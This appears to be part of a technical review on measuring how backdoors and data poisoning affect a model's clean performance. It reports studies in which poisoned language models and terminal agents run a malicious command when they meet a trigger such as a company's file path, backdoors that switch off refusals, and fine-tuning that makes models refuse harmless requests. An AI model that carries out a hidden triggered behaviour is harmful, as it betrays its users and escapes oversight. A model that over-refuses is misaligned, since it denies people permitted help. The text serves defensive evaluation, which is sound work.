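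On eight standard tests of language and reasoning, one of these models scored between 1.0 points lower and 0.6 points higher than the original model. The largest loss was on a logic test where the original scored only 23%. This comparison is more like-for-like than the one for Llama, because the extra training resembled the model's earlier training. But the tests came after 995 further steps of clean training had partly weakened the backdoor, so they show only that a weakened backdoor did no visible harm.

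### Agents that run commands

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the most recent large experiment, reported in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, then turned each into an agent that carries out requests by writing terminal commands. The poison was at most 0.1% of the pre-training data, and all later training was clean. The hidden behaviour was to run a malicious command.

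After pre-training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned model. When given 300 ordinary requests after all the training, the poisoned agents began with the right command 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the unpoisoned agent. The poisoned agents produced exactly the expected command 11.5% of the time, and the unpoisoned agent did so 11.9% of the time.

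None of these differences suggests a loss, but Hu and colleagues trained only one unpoisoned model of each size, while they trained most poisoned models three times with different random seeds. They therefore can't say how much an unpoisoned model's score varies from run to run. With 300 requests, chance alone typically moves a score near 65% by almost 3 points, and the 0.4-point difference in exact matches amounts to about one request.

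The equal benchmark scores also can't show that a strongly active backdoor leaves clean performance intact, because the backdoor had barely begun to work at that stage. The models hadn't yet learned the chat format in which the researchers tested it. The 58.5% is an average over two triggers and two kinds of poisoned data. The most effective combination produced the malicious command in 3.8% of attempts on average, and the others in 0.0%.

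The test of finished agents is better in this respect, although it too combines results for two triggers of very different strength. An ordinary file path containing a particular company's name produced the malicious command in 50.9% of attempts, and at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts. The other trigger was a rare string of symbols, with figures of only 1.8% and 10.5%. Taken alone, the 92.7% figure would overstate how often the command appears in a single attempt.

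None of the finished poisoned agents produced the malicious command on the 300 ordinary requests. On trigger-free versions of the prompts used to test the rare string, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of attempts. Even at that rate, false activations could matter for an agent that acts all day. Up to 1.0% of these prompts led to the command at least once in 32 attempts. The unpoisoned models never produced it.

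Hu and colleagues don't report testing the file-path backdoor on near-triggers, such as paths that contain a different company's name. Such paths are common on real machines, so the published false activation rates are weak evidence of how the backdoor would behave in offices where the trigger never appears.

### Conditional behaviours with a benign purpose

Developers can also use triggers openly, for instance to switch on a stricter safety mode. In *Backdoor4Good*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained four triggered behaviours into each of four open language models with 7 to 13 billion parameters: refusing harmful requests, adopting a set style, unlocking restricted answers and identifying the model's owner.

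These developers still need the model to work normally without the trigger, even though they have no reason to hide the behaviour. Across the 16 combinations of model and behaviour, the behaviour appeared on 82% to 100% of triggered inputs and at most 4% of clean inputs. In 12 combinations, it never appeared on clean inputs.

The numbers Li and colleagues published can't establish their conclusion that general abilities survived. The paper reports the original models' scores only in a plot, and it includes no model fine-tuned without the trigger. In one of the five ability tests, models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every model scored exactly 50%, the score expected from guessing, so the score had almost no room to fall.

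Other scores varied a good deal. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B judged whether film reviews were positive with 86% accuracy after training for the safety behaviour and 72% after training for restricted answers, so at least one of those versions probably differs noticeably from the original model. Half of the fine-tuning examples carried the trigger, and at that poison rate, mixing in clean data no longer guarantees much protection.

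### Poisoning by labels alone

The largest documented losses of clean accuracy occur when the attacker can change labels but not images. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared several such attacks on six image datasets. Earlier methods often lost more than 8 points of clean accuracy on average to exceed an attack success rate of 50%.

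The trigger in these attacks has to be something that already occurs in the training images. Test images come from the same source, so some of them also contain the trigger and activate the backdoor. Even a backdoor that responds only to its trigger therefore lowers clean accuracy, though Xu and colleagues note that the drop needn't equal the poison rate.

Their own method lost less than 1 point of clean accuracy on every dataset while succeeding on at least 90% of triggered images. A backdoor made with labels alone can therefore reduce clean accuracy very little if its trigger is easy to distinguish from ordinary variation, so testers can't assume that label tampering will lower average clean accuracy noticeably.

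Damage to a single class can also be hard to see in an average. On a collection of photographs that may each contain several objects, a model backdoored with one earlier method scored 91.8 out of 100 overall for ranking images by the objects in them. For the source class, whose images the attacker had relabelled as another class, it scored only 74.8. With the newer method, the scores were 93.9 overall and 93.5 for the source class. The earlier method scored about 2 points lower overall but nearly 19 points lower on the source class. This is the problem with a poison rate that is low overall but high within one topic.

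A trigger made of ordinary content can reduce clean performance in other attacks too, as with the blended images that Zhang and colleagues tested. The file-path trigger in the agent experiment is also ordinary content, but the clean tests showed no loss. The tests would probably have missed any loss if few or none of the 300 requests contained such a path.

### High poison rates and small models

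In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) trained three simple kinds of classifier on 8,000 images of digits or clothes, with 5%, 10% or 20% of the training data poisoned. They tested each poisoned model on 2,000 clean images and compared it with the same model trained on clean data.

The backdoor worked on at least 96.7% of triggered images in all 18 conditions. On images of digits, clean accuracy never fell by more than 1.2 points, and it rose slightly in three of the nine cases. The largest loss was on images of clothes, where the clean accuracy of a linear support vector machine (a classifier that separates classes with flat boundaries) fell from 76.7% to 73.4% at a poison rate of 20%.

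That 3.3-point loss fits two of the predicted causes. The clean examples limit the damage much less at 20% than at 1%, and a linear model has little spare capacity. The triggered images also replaced clean ones, leaving the model fewer clean examples to learn from. A random forest, which combines many decision trees and can fit more complicated patterns, never lost more than 0.7 points.

But capacity can't be the whole explanation, because logistic regression is also linear and lost at most 1.0 point. The support vector machine lost only 0.3 points at a poison rate of 10%, so its accuracy didn't fall steadily as the rate rose. Khan and Abusaqer used a single random seed, so some of the 3.3-point loss may be due to chance.

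Training on unmarked images with random wrong labels lowered accuracy by up to 7.1 points. These labels directly contradict the clean data, since no feature of the image indicates when the wrong answer applies. When a trigger marked the mislabeled images, the same models could learn both answers and usually kept most of their accuracy.

Gu and colleagues found in 2017 that as the poison rate (the share of triggered images in the training data) increased, their digit network's error rose on clean images and fell on triggered ones. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a high poison rate also tends to shift a model's overall predictions towards the attacker's chosen class. A tester can look for this shift by counting how often the model gives each answer, even when its accuracy looks normal.

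### The results side by side

The clean figures below run from the reference model to the backdoored one. "Points" are percentage points.

| Study | Model | Reference | Clean change | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Digit network, next-digit backdoor | Clean network | 99.50% to 99.52% | 99.4% |
| Gu and colleagues | US traffic signs, three stickers | One clean network | 90.0% to 87.1–90.2% | 90.3–94.2% |
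| Gu and colleagues | Retrained Swedish network | Clean network retrained the same way | 72.7% to 74.9% | Accuracy with trigger 61.6% (reference 70.2%) |
| Gu and colleagues | Same, trigger response amplified 100 times | Same | 72.7% to 59.4% | Accuracy with trigger 30.8% |
| Umer and colleagues | EWC network, split digits | Unpoisoned EWC network | 99.1% to 98.8–99.2% | Not reported separately |
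| Umer and colleagues | EWC network, shuffled digits | Unpoisoned EWC network | 97.1% to 96.5–96.6% | Not reported separately |
| Souly and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ARC-Easy | Fine-tuned without poison | 50% to 75% (original model 95%) | 96% |
| Souly and colleagues | Pythia-6.9B, eight tests | Original model | −1.0 to +0.6 points | Partly faded when tested |
| Hu and colleagues | 4-billion models after pre-training | One unpoisoned run | 58.3% to 58.5% | 0.0–3.8% per attempt |
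| Hu and colleagues | Finished 4-billion agents, first command word | One unpoisoned run | 64.6% to 67.2% | 50.9% (file path) or 1.8% (rare string) per attempt |
| Li and colleagues | Four models, benign behaviours | Original models, in a plot only | No figures for the reference | 82–100% |
| Xu and colleagues | Image models, earlier label-only attacks | Model without the backdoor | Often more than 8 points lost | Just over 50% |
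| Xu and colleagues | Image models, newer label-only attack | Model without the backdoor | Less than 1 point lost | At least 90% |
| Khan and Abusaqer | Linear support vector machine, clothes, 20% poison | Same model on clean data | 76.7% to 73.4% | 99.4% |

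## Measuring what ordinary fine-tuning makes a model forget

Harmless fine-tuning also lowers some of a model's scores, so scoring lower than before fine-tuning is not evidence of a backdoor. For instance, Souly and colleagues' Llama model got worse at school science after fine-tuning, whether or not the training data was poisoned. An evaluator therefore first needs to measure how much harmless fine-tuning lowers the scores.

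### Splitting a drop in two

This takes three scores on the same test, from the base model, the matched clean model and the suspect:

base − suspect = (base − matched clean) + (matched clean − suspect)

Suppose the base model scores 70.0, a model fine-tuned without the triggered data scores 66.5, and the suspect scores 66.3. The suspect is 3.7 points below the base model, but 3.5 of those points are ordinary forgetting. The triggered data may have caused the remaining 0.2-point drop, but so could chance, since 0.2 points on a 1,000-question test is two questions.

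The split can also reveal a loss that a comparison with the base model alone would miss. If the base model scored 70.0, the model fine-tuned without the trigger 72.0, and the suspect 69.8, the suspect would be only 0.2 points below the base model but 2.2 points below what the same fine-tuning achieves without the trigger.

Either part can be negative. The second was negative for the Llama model on school science, where the poisoned version outscored the version fine-tuned without poison.

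### Forgetting, backward transfer and a table of scores

For one round of fine-tuning, forgetting is simply accuracy before minus accuracy after. Longer sequences of tasks need a table. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, proposed testing the model on every task each time it finishes learning one. Here are made-up results for three tasks, in percent:

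| Tested after learning | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 80 | – | – |
| Task 2 | 84 | 90 | – |
| Task 3 | 74 | 85 | 88 |

Average accuracy is the mean of the last row, 82.3%. Backward transfer compares each earlier task's final score with its score just after the model learned it:

backward transfer = [(74 − 80) + (85 − 90)] / 2 = −5.5

Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, objected that this ignores what happens in between. Task 1 had risen to 84% before it fell. Their measure, average forgetting, starts from the best earlier score:

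average forgetting = [(84 − 74) + (90 − 85)] / 2 = 7.5

Average forgetting can be above zero even when the model has forgotten nothing, because it is measured from the best of several noisy scores, which is often high by chance.

Researchers don't use these names consistently, so a published figure is hard to interpret without its formula. *FreeMOCA* (2026) defines backward transfer as an average over every later stage, not just the last, which gives −2.3 for the same table. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) reverses the sign of the original measure and calls the result negative backward transfer, which gives 5.5.

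The choice between average forgetting and backward transfer matters less for a downloaded model that someone has fine-tuned once. The evaluator treats each of the base model's abilities as an earlier task with a single score from before fine-tuning, so average forgetting is backward transfer with the sign reversed.

Accuracy can also stay the same while the model loses some answers and gains others. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore count the questions that go from right to wrong separately from those that go from wrong to right. They also subtract the changes they would expect from guessing. With k answer options, the correction is:

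corrected forgetting = share going from right to wrong − [(1 − accuracy before)/(k − 1)] × (1 − accuracy after)

Suppose a model gets 350 of 500 four-option questions right both before and after fine-tuning, but 40 answers changed from right to wrong and another 40 from wrong to right. Raw forgetting is 40/500, or 8%. The correction for guessing is (0.3/3) × 0.3 = 3%, so estimated forgetting is 5%, or 25 questions, even though accuracy is unchanged.

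The correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the options. It doesn't remove changes caused by randomness in text generation. Running the base model twice and counting the answers that differ shows roughly how common these changes are.

### How much current models forget

The amount depends heavily on the training settings. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, and measured five other abilities before and after. They compared two versions of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate given answers, with a form of reinforcement learning, in which it generates its own answers and training rewards the good ones. The changes are in percentage points, averaged over three runs:

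| Training | MMLU | Five other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, learning rate 0.00005, batches of 128 | +9.3 | −33.0 |
| Supervised, learning rate 0.00001, batches of 16 | +12.1 | +0.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | +12.0 | −1.2 |

The learning rate sets the size of each training step. Here the lower rate was better on both counts, but scores on the new task often don't reveal forgetting. When Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools, two settings scored 67.4% and 66.3% on the new task. The first lowered the average score on six older abilities from 65.0% to 54.3%, while the second lowered it only to 63.5%. Neither the training loss nor the distance the weights had moved distinguished damaging runs from harmless ones.

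A developer who picks fine-tuning settings by the new task's score can unintentionally choose settings that damage the model's earlier abilities. If an evaluator then trains the clean comparison model with milder settings, they will mistake ordinary forgetting for an effect of the trigger.

Surveys of released models also disagree. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports an average loss of 33.2 points across 19 pairs of parent and fine-tuned models. Its eight coding models fell from an average of 95.9% to 62.2% at answering questions in a conversation, and one lost 73.4 points. Harmon and colleagues, however, found mostly low to moderate forgetting across almost 30 combinations of model and training.

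The two surveys used different models and tests, and some of the gap may come from answer formats. Harmon and colleagues found coding models that put their answers inside Python code or replied with a number when the test required a letter. A tester whose software misses such answers will record them as forgotten.

### Low-rank adapters

Many people fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, LoRA learns two thin tables, 4,096 by r and r by 4,096, and adds their product to the original. If r, the rank, is 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.8% as many.

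Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) made the standard comparison of full fine-tuning and LoRA adapters in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained Llama-2-7B on programming or mathematics and tested it on common sense and school science. After instruction training on programming, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 41.4% on these older abilities, and a model with a rank-64 adapter averaged 50.9%. But the rank-64 adapter solved only 41.7% of programming problems after four passes through the data, while full fine-tuning reached a best of 49.7%. A rank-256 adapter closed this gap and still forgot less than full fine-tuning. After training on mathematics, the difference in forgetting was small, with the rank-256 adapter averaging 56.7% on the older abilities and full fine-tuning 55.9%.

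Later work supports the title with some qualifications. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that adapters forget less even when both methods fit the new task equally well, but that they can forget more at high learning rates. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), plain LoRA still caused a substantial loss, and a penalty on important weights, similar in spirit to EWC, reduced that loss by roughly 4 points. *CapTrack* found the same trade-off on legal data, where models trained with higher ranks learned more law and forgot more of everything else. Evaluators therefore still have to measure forgetting when a developer says it trained only an adapter.

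### Supervised training and reinforcement learning

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use. They produced dozens of models with different settings and tested six older abilities. Reinforcement learning left those abilities nearly unchanged as the new skill improved, while supervised training weakened them, most sharply when the new skill was mathematics.

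*Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025) reports a similar gap between supervised training and reinforcement learning. Supervised training on a series of tasks cut the model's score on a hard knowledge test from 47.5% to 30.6%, while reinforcement learning preserved general abilities. Supervised training on all the new tasks at once still lowered the score by 14.3 points, presumably because the combined data didn't include the old data.

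Shenfeld and colleagues trace the difference to how far training moves the model's answers. They measure this with the KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as those probabilities differ more. The divergence on the new task alone accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among their language models and 96% in a small image network. Reinforcement learning moves the model less because it reinforces answers the model already gives. In the image network, supervised training on labels chosen to minimise the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

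*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes reduced forgetting to training on the model's own answers, and found that supervised training on answers regenerated at the start of each pass could be enough to reduce it.

Joshi and colleagues dispute this account because their gentler supervised run trained on other people's answers and caused no measurable forgetting. I would not go as far as they do, and not all of their own results support their conclusion.

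Their 1-billion-parameter Llama lost 2.7 points on older abilities under the gentler supervised setting but only 0.1 under reinforcement learning. It also learned more under reinforcement learning. Shenfeld and colleagues had tried many settings too, so poor tuning may not explain the whole gap they found. The advantage of reinforcement learning is probably real but smaller than the first comparisons suggested.

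### Model size

Larger models do not reliably forget less. Harmon and colleagues found that forgetting usually decreased with model size, though not clearly after heavy reasoning training. *CapTrack* tested seven models with 4 to 80 billion parameters and found no consistent effect of size. When Joshi and colleagues moved from a 7-billion-parameter model to a 14-billion-parameter one, aggressive settings still caused catastrophic forgetting.

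### Losses that a little retraining reverses

A model can fail a test on information it still retains. Zheng, Cai and colleagues showed this in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025). They trained a model on facts about 100,000 fictional people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to around 10%.

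They then retrained copies of the model briefly on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for the model at step 150 and to 96% for the model at the end of training. The retraining questions didn't contain the answers to the test questions, so the model must have kept those facts and only stopped producing them.

Results from Joshi and colleagues fit this. At the highest learning rate, scores fell by 20 to 49 points on tests that required free writing and by 3 to 8 points on tests with fixed answer options.

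Other repairs work less well. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) locates much of the forgetting in the output weights for tokens that are rare in the new data. Editing those weights after fine-tuning recovered less than 5% of the loss, whereas changing the training method prevented 39% to 68% of it in the seven stable settings. This doesn't contradict Zheng and colleagues, who retrained the model instead of editing it.

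If a model recovers quickly when retrained, an evaluator can tell what kind of loss occurred. But users get the model without that retraining, so the score before any retraining is the one to use in the two-part split.

### Which abilities to test

Forgetting is uneven across abilities, so the evaluator should make the split separately for each one. If nine abilities rise by 0.22 points and the tenth falls by 4, the average drops by only 0.2.

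Averages from real tests hide losses of this kind. After training on legal data, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model in *CapTrack* gained 0.4% on a knowledge test and 0.7% on following instructions but lost 16.4% on multilingual tests, all relative to its earlier scores. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) gives results by subject for a model fine-tuned on a small set of reasoning problems. The model's engineering score fell by 11.97% and its business score by 0.12%, while the plain average over 14 subjects fell by about 2.7%.

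*CapTrack* sorts abilities into what a model can do, what it does by default and how reliably it carries out instructions. A reasonable selection for a general chat model covers all three:

- knowledge, mathematics, programming and other languages
- answer length, and willingness to answer both harmful and harmless requests
- required formats, tool use and conversations with several turns

The tests should include open-ended answers as well as multiple choice. After Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on bar-exam questions, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell only from 71.8% to 71.6%, but its instruction-following score fell from 73.3% to 50.4% and its mathematics score from 72.3% to 52.9%.

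They also found that three tests, of knowledge, mathematics and refusals, led them to the same training settings as all nine. Using only those three would reduce the testing a developer has to do, but an evaluator has less reason to rely on them, because triggered data about one narrow topic could harm an ability that doesn't rise and fall with the others.

### Trained refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken this training. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on school mathematics substantially reduced the safety of two open models, though less than training on harmful data did. In the bar-exam experiment, the score for refusing harmful prompts fell from 77.2% to 65.2%.

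A model that stops refusing harmful requests may still recognise them as harmful. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that fine-tuning suppressed refusal in audio models but left their detection of harm intact. A few examples can also restore refusals. Zheng and colleagues reduced a Llama 2 chat model's safety score from 100% to 0% with ten examples that trained it to obey, then restored it to about 99% with ten examples of refusals.

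Fine-tuning can also make a model refuse too much. In *CapTrack*, instruction training on legal data made the Gemma models 54.9% less likely to attempt incomplete but harmless requests. A test of refusals therefore needs both harmful and harmless prompts.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) uses "attack success rate" for the share of harmful prompts that get an unsafe answer, with no trigger involved, so a high rate in that paper is not evidence of a backdoor.

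The two-part split works for refusals too. Suppose the base version of the geography model refuses 98% of harmful requests, the matched clean model 80% and the suspect 79%. The suspect is much less safe than the base model, but ordinary fine-tuning on geography accounts for 18 of the 19 points it lost.

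## Choosing the comparison model, the test inputs and the scores

To separate the drop in clean accuracy caused by the backdoor from the drop caused by ordinary fine-tuning, the evaluator first has to train a matched clean model or find a substitute. The evaluator then has to test both models on the same inputs and score them the same way.

### Training a matched clean model

A matched clean model starts from the same version of the base model as the suspect model. It is trained on the same data, except for the triggered examples, and with the same settings, including learning rate, batch size, number of passes and adapter rank.

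In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained a clean comparison model for every configuration in a collection of about 800 backdoored language models. For backdoors that switch off refusals, the training data had three parts: harmful requests with the trigger and a compliant answer, the same requests without the trigger and with a refusal, and ordinary instructions. They trained the clean model on only the last two parts. Keeping the refusals avoids the problem in Souly and colleagues' Llama comparison, where the unpoisoned dataset apparently contained no refusals.

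Removing the triggered examples also shortens training. With 10,000 examples, a poison rate of 1% and batches of 16, one pass takes 619 steps instead of 625, which hardly matters. At a poison rate of 50%, it takes half as many steps. The evaluator can keep the length the same by replacing the triggered examples with the same inputs, without the trigger and with correct answers. This also keeps the mix of topics the same. If all the triggered examples were about Kenya, deleting them would leave the clean model with fewer training examples about Kenya.

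To train a clean comparison model on the same data, the evaluator needs to know which examples contain the trigger so they can be removed. A company that only suspects its data is poisoned might miss some of them and train a "clean" model with the same backdoor.

The clean model has to receive any later treatment that the backdoored model receives. *When the World Lies* (2026) describes backdoors in world models, which are networks that predict how an environment will respond to a controller's actions. The score is the return, the total reward the controller earns. After further training at a high learning rate on a small amount of clean data, the backdoored model's return without the trigger was only 52.0, compared with 963.6 after gentler training. But a clean model given the same high-rate training scored 50.8, so the backdoor did not cause the low return.

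With more data and the same high learning rate, the backdoored model scored 647.8 and the clean one 155.7. Such a large advantage probably comes from variation between runs at that learning rate rather than from the backdoor.

### Several seeds

A random seed determines choices such as the order of the training examples and the starting values of any new weights. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large on 13 tasks, using five seeds for each. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, accuracy averaged 85.05% with a standard deviation of 0.24 points. (The paper calls this figure the variance, but its formula takes the square root.)

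On one version of a task that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another, the runs averaged 69.6%, with a standard deviation of 18.2 points. Two runs at about 47% and three at about 84% would produce those figures, so some runs probably failed to learn the task. If an evaluator's only clean model came from a failed run, they would badly underestimate normal performance.

Training the clean model with the suspect model's random seed doesn't solve this, because removing examples changes the batches. It is better to train several clean models and report the average and range of their scores beside the suspect model's score.

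### When the training data are missing

Hughes and colleagues argue that it is unrealistic to assume an auditor has the training data or a trusted clean model. Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model often has neither.

The best substitute is to fine-tune the same base model on similar data from a trusted source. Joshi and colleagues found that training settings strongly affect forgetting, and the supplier's settings may be unknown, so the evaluator can train one version gently and another aggressively. If the suspect model's loss falls between theirs, ordinary forgetting could explain it. Other people's fine-tunes of the same base model are easier to use, but they may have been trained on very different data or contain backdoors of their own.

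Comparing the suspect model with the base model requires no training. But the difference between them includes all the ordinary forgetting from fine-tuning, and the comparison is of little use for a task the base model never learned.

Published scores are the weakest substitute. Whoever produced them may have used different prompts, worked examples or scoring rules, and a supplier's figures for its own model aren't independent evidence. Published scores are more useful for checking the evaluator's set-up. If the evaluator runs the base model on a benchmark and gets a score several points away from the published one, the two set-ups probably differ.

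### Choosing the test inputs

Most of the test set should be held-out examples from the model's main task. Public benchmark questions may have been in a downloaded model's training data, so newly written questions are safer.

A second set of test inputs should cover wider use, including older abilities that fine-tuning may have damaged. Real requests from the model's future users are useful because they contain abbreviations, file paths and long pasted documents that benchmarks often omit.

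The evaluator should report results separately for each class, topic and benchmark. In the ToxScreen collection, average accuracy over four benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of the matched clean model's, but accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, changed by up to 10%. It fell in models with refusal backdoors and rose in models whose triggers made them negative about a subject, so much of the change would cancel out in an average over both groups.

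If the evaluator suspects a particular trigger, the test set should also include near-trigger inputs, which don't have to look like the trigger. Hughes and colleagues trained one backdoor on phrases referring to Joe Biden. Phrases referring to Donald Trump and Barack Obama activated it up to 97% of the time, which testing only variant spellings of "Biden" would not have revealed.

A suspected trigger also needs testing on every class, because a backdoor may work on only one. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes image backdoors of this kind from a US intelligence research programme.

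### Checking the clean inputs for triggers

Some triggers are more likely than others to appear in ordinary test items. Reese and colleagues note that common phrases are less noticeable as triggers than random words, but also appear in harmless use. One of the ToxScreen triggers was "pls", which many people type for "please".

Sometimes a whole test set meets the trigger condition. *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (2026) describes a backdoor that activated on code importing Flask, a web framework. Every item in one of the test sets imported Flask, so the researchers measured false activations on 28 other samples. With so few samples, a single false activation would make the rate 3.6%.

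In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the length of the input rather than a word, and clean accuracy covers only inputs that don't meet the length condition. Searching the text for strange phrases would miss this backdoor, but comparing accuracy on short and long inputs might reveal it.

An evaluator who knows the trigger should search the test set for it and its variants, then report accuracy with and without the items that contain them. Accuracy without those items is the true clean accuracy, but accuracy on the full set is closer to what users will experience. An evaluator who doesn't know the trigger can only split the results by topic, length and source and look for unexpected drops in accuracy.

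### Scores for classifiers

For a classifier, two figures compare the suspect's clean accuracy with that of the matched clean models:

change in clean accuracy = suspect's clean accuracy − average for the matched clean models

clean-accuracy retention = suspect's clean accuracy / average for the matched clean models

Suppose three matched clean versions of the geography model answer 438, 441 and 444 of 500 questions correctly, and the suspect answers 436. The clean average is 88.2% and the suspect's accuracy is 87.2%. The change is −1.0 percentage point, and retention is 98.9%.

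The evaluator should also calculate both figures for each class.

### Scores for language models

Benchmark accuracy works as it does for a classifier if the scoring software recognises the model's answers. Free writing and refusals require other scores.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a given text:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each correct next token)

A perplexity of 1 means perfect prediction, and higher values are worse. Perplexity can barely change when a model gets a fact wrong. Suppose the reference answer has 100 tokens and the probability of the one that states the fact, "Nairobi", falls from 0.9 to 0.1. If the other probabilities stay the same, a perplexity of 1.40 rises only to 1.43.

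*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares poisoned models with models fine-tuned the same way without poison, using perplexity and two measures of similarity to reference answers. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics, one kind of poisoning left perplexity at 1.40 but lowered BLEU, which measures word sequences shared with the reference answers, from 35.4 to 32.5. The lower BLEU score shows that the model's writing changed, but it doesn't prove that the answers got worse, since a correct answer can use different words.

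In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), a backdoored model complied with 18% of harmful requests that had no trigger. The paper attributes this to the model's own tendency to comply, not to the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues found a rate of 45% in a 12-billion-parameter model and interpreted it as the backdoor partly leaking into ordinary use. The suspect model's refusal rate is not enough on its own to tell these explanations apart.

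Papers also sometimes report the results of a refusal test as "clean accuracy", as in Souly and colleagues' Llama experiment. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) does the same, reporting 98.7% for TinyLlama, 84.2% for Llama-2-7B and 78.9% for Mistral-7B. It concludes that Llama-type models keep a backdoor more separate from normal task performance. Refusal scores can't show that, and the models may have refused at different rates before anyone added the backdoor.

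For open-ended answers, another language model can act as the judge. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) defines clean accuracy as the share of responses that correctly follow the instruction, based on a judge's yes-or-no verdicts. This measure misses answers that get worse but still pass. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) uses MT-Bench, in which a judge scores answers in a short conversation, and reports a drop of less than 1% from the original models. With either kind of score, the judge's instructions should be the same for both models and shouldn't reveal which one wrote the answer.

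### Scores for agents

An agent's basic score is the share of tasks it completes, as judged by a verifier. *BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses exact matches for questions, unit tests for code, task completion for web browsing and safety rules for driving. It inserts triggers through an agent's plans, memory or tools instead of training them into the model's weights, but the same verifiers would work for a fine-tuned model.

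"Accuracy under attack" is measured on runs that contain the trigger, so it isn't clean accuracy. In one coding test, an agent showed the attacker's behaviour in 88.34% of triggered runs and still passed 75.89% of the tasks, compared with 78.45% without a trigger. A verifier that checks only whether the code works can miss a harmful action along the way, so the evaluator should also inspect the agent's commands and tool calls.

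Hu and colleagues scored their command-line agents by comparing each command with a reference answer. Requiring an exact match can reject a correct command, such as `ls -la` when the reference is `ls -al`. Matching only the start of the command can accept one that runs the right program on the wrong file. Running the command in a sandbox and checking the result would avoid both problems.

### What papers of 2026 call utility

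Papers on backdoors often call a model's ordinary performance its "utility", but they measure it in very different ways. For example, *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) uses only MMLU.

| Source | Measure of ordinary performance | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | Accuracy on four benchmarks | Matched clean model |
| Hu and colleagues | Five benchmarks, then matches with reference commands | Unpoisoned model trained the same way |
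| *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* | Perplexity, BLEU and similarity of meaning | Same fine-tune without poison |
| Das and colleagues | MMLU accuracy | Untouched chat model |
| *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* | MT-Bench score | Original models |
| Li and colleagues | TruthfulQA, MT-Bench and three language tasks | Original models |
| Makhlouf and colleagues | Refusal of harmful requests without the trigger | Other backdoored models |
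| Feng and colleagues | Task success judged by a verifier | Agent without a trigger |

A claim that a backdoor "preserved utility" therefore means little until the reader knows both the measure and the comparison model.

### Equal accuracy, different answers

Equal accuracy can hide differences between two models' answers, just as it can hide answers that change during fine-tuning. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency*, distinguish global consistency, which compares overall results such as clean accuracy, from instance-wise consistency, which compares the models' outputs on each input. (This is a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who measured gradient angles.)

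The simplest instance-wise measure is per-item agreement:

agreement = number of inputs on which both models give the same answer / number of inputs

If two geography models each answer 440 of 500 questions correctly, they can agree on anywhere from 76% to 100% of the questions. Agreement is lowest when the 60 questions one model gets wrong are all different from the 60 the other gets wrong, because they then disagree on 120 questions.

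Zhou and colleagues measured agreement between clean models trained with different seeds. Agreement averaged 94.78% on BoolQ, where both models were right on 82.44% of questions. On COPA, a small test about causes and effects, average accuracy was 73.2% and agreement was only 67.6%. A suspect model that disagrees with a clean model on 5% of BoolQ questions therefore differs from it about as much as another clean model would.

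Readers can also use simple arithmetic to find mistakes in published agreement figures. If two models have an average accuracy of 90.34%, they must both be right, and therefore agree, on at least 80.7% of questions. Zhou and colleagues report 52.33% agreement for one task with that average accuracy, which must be an error.

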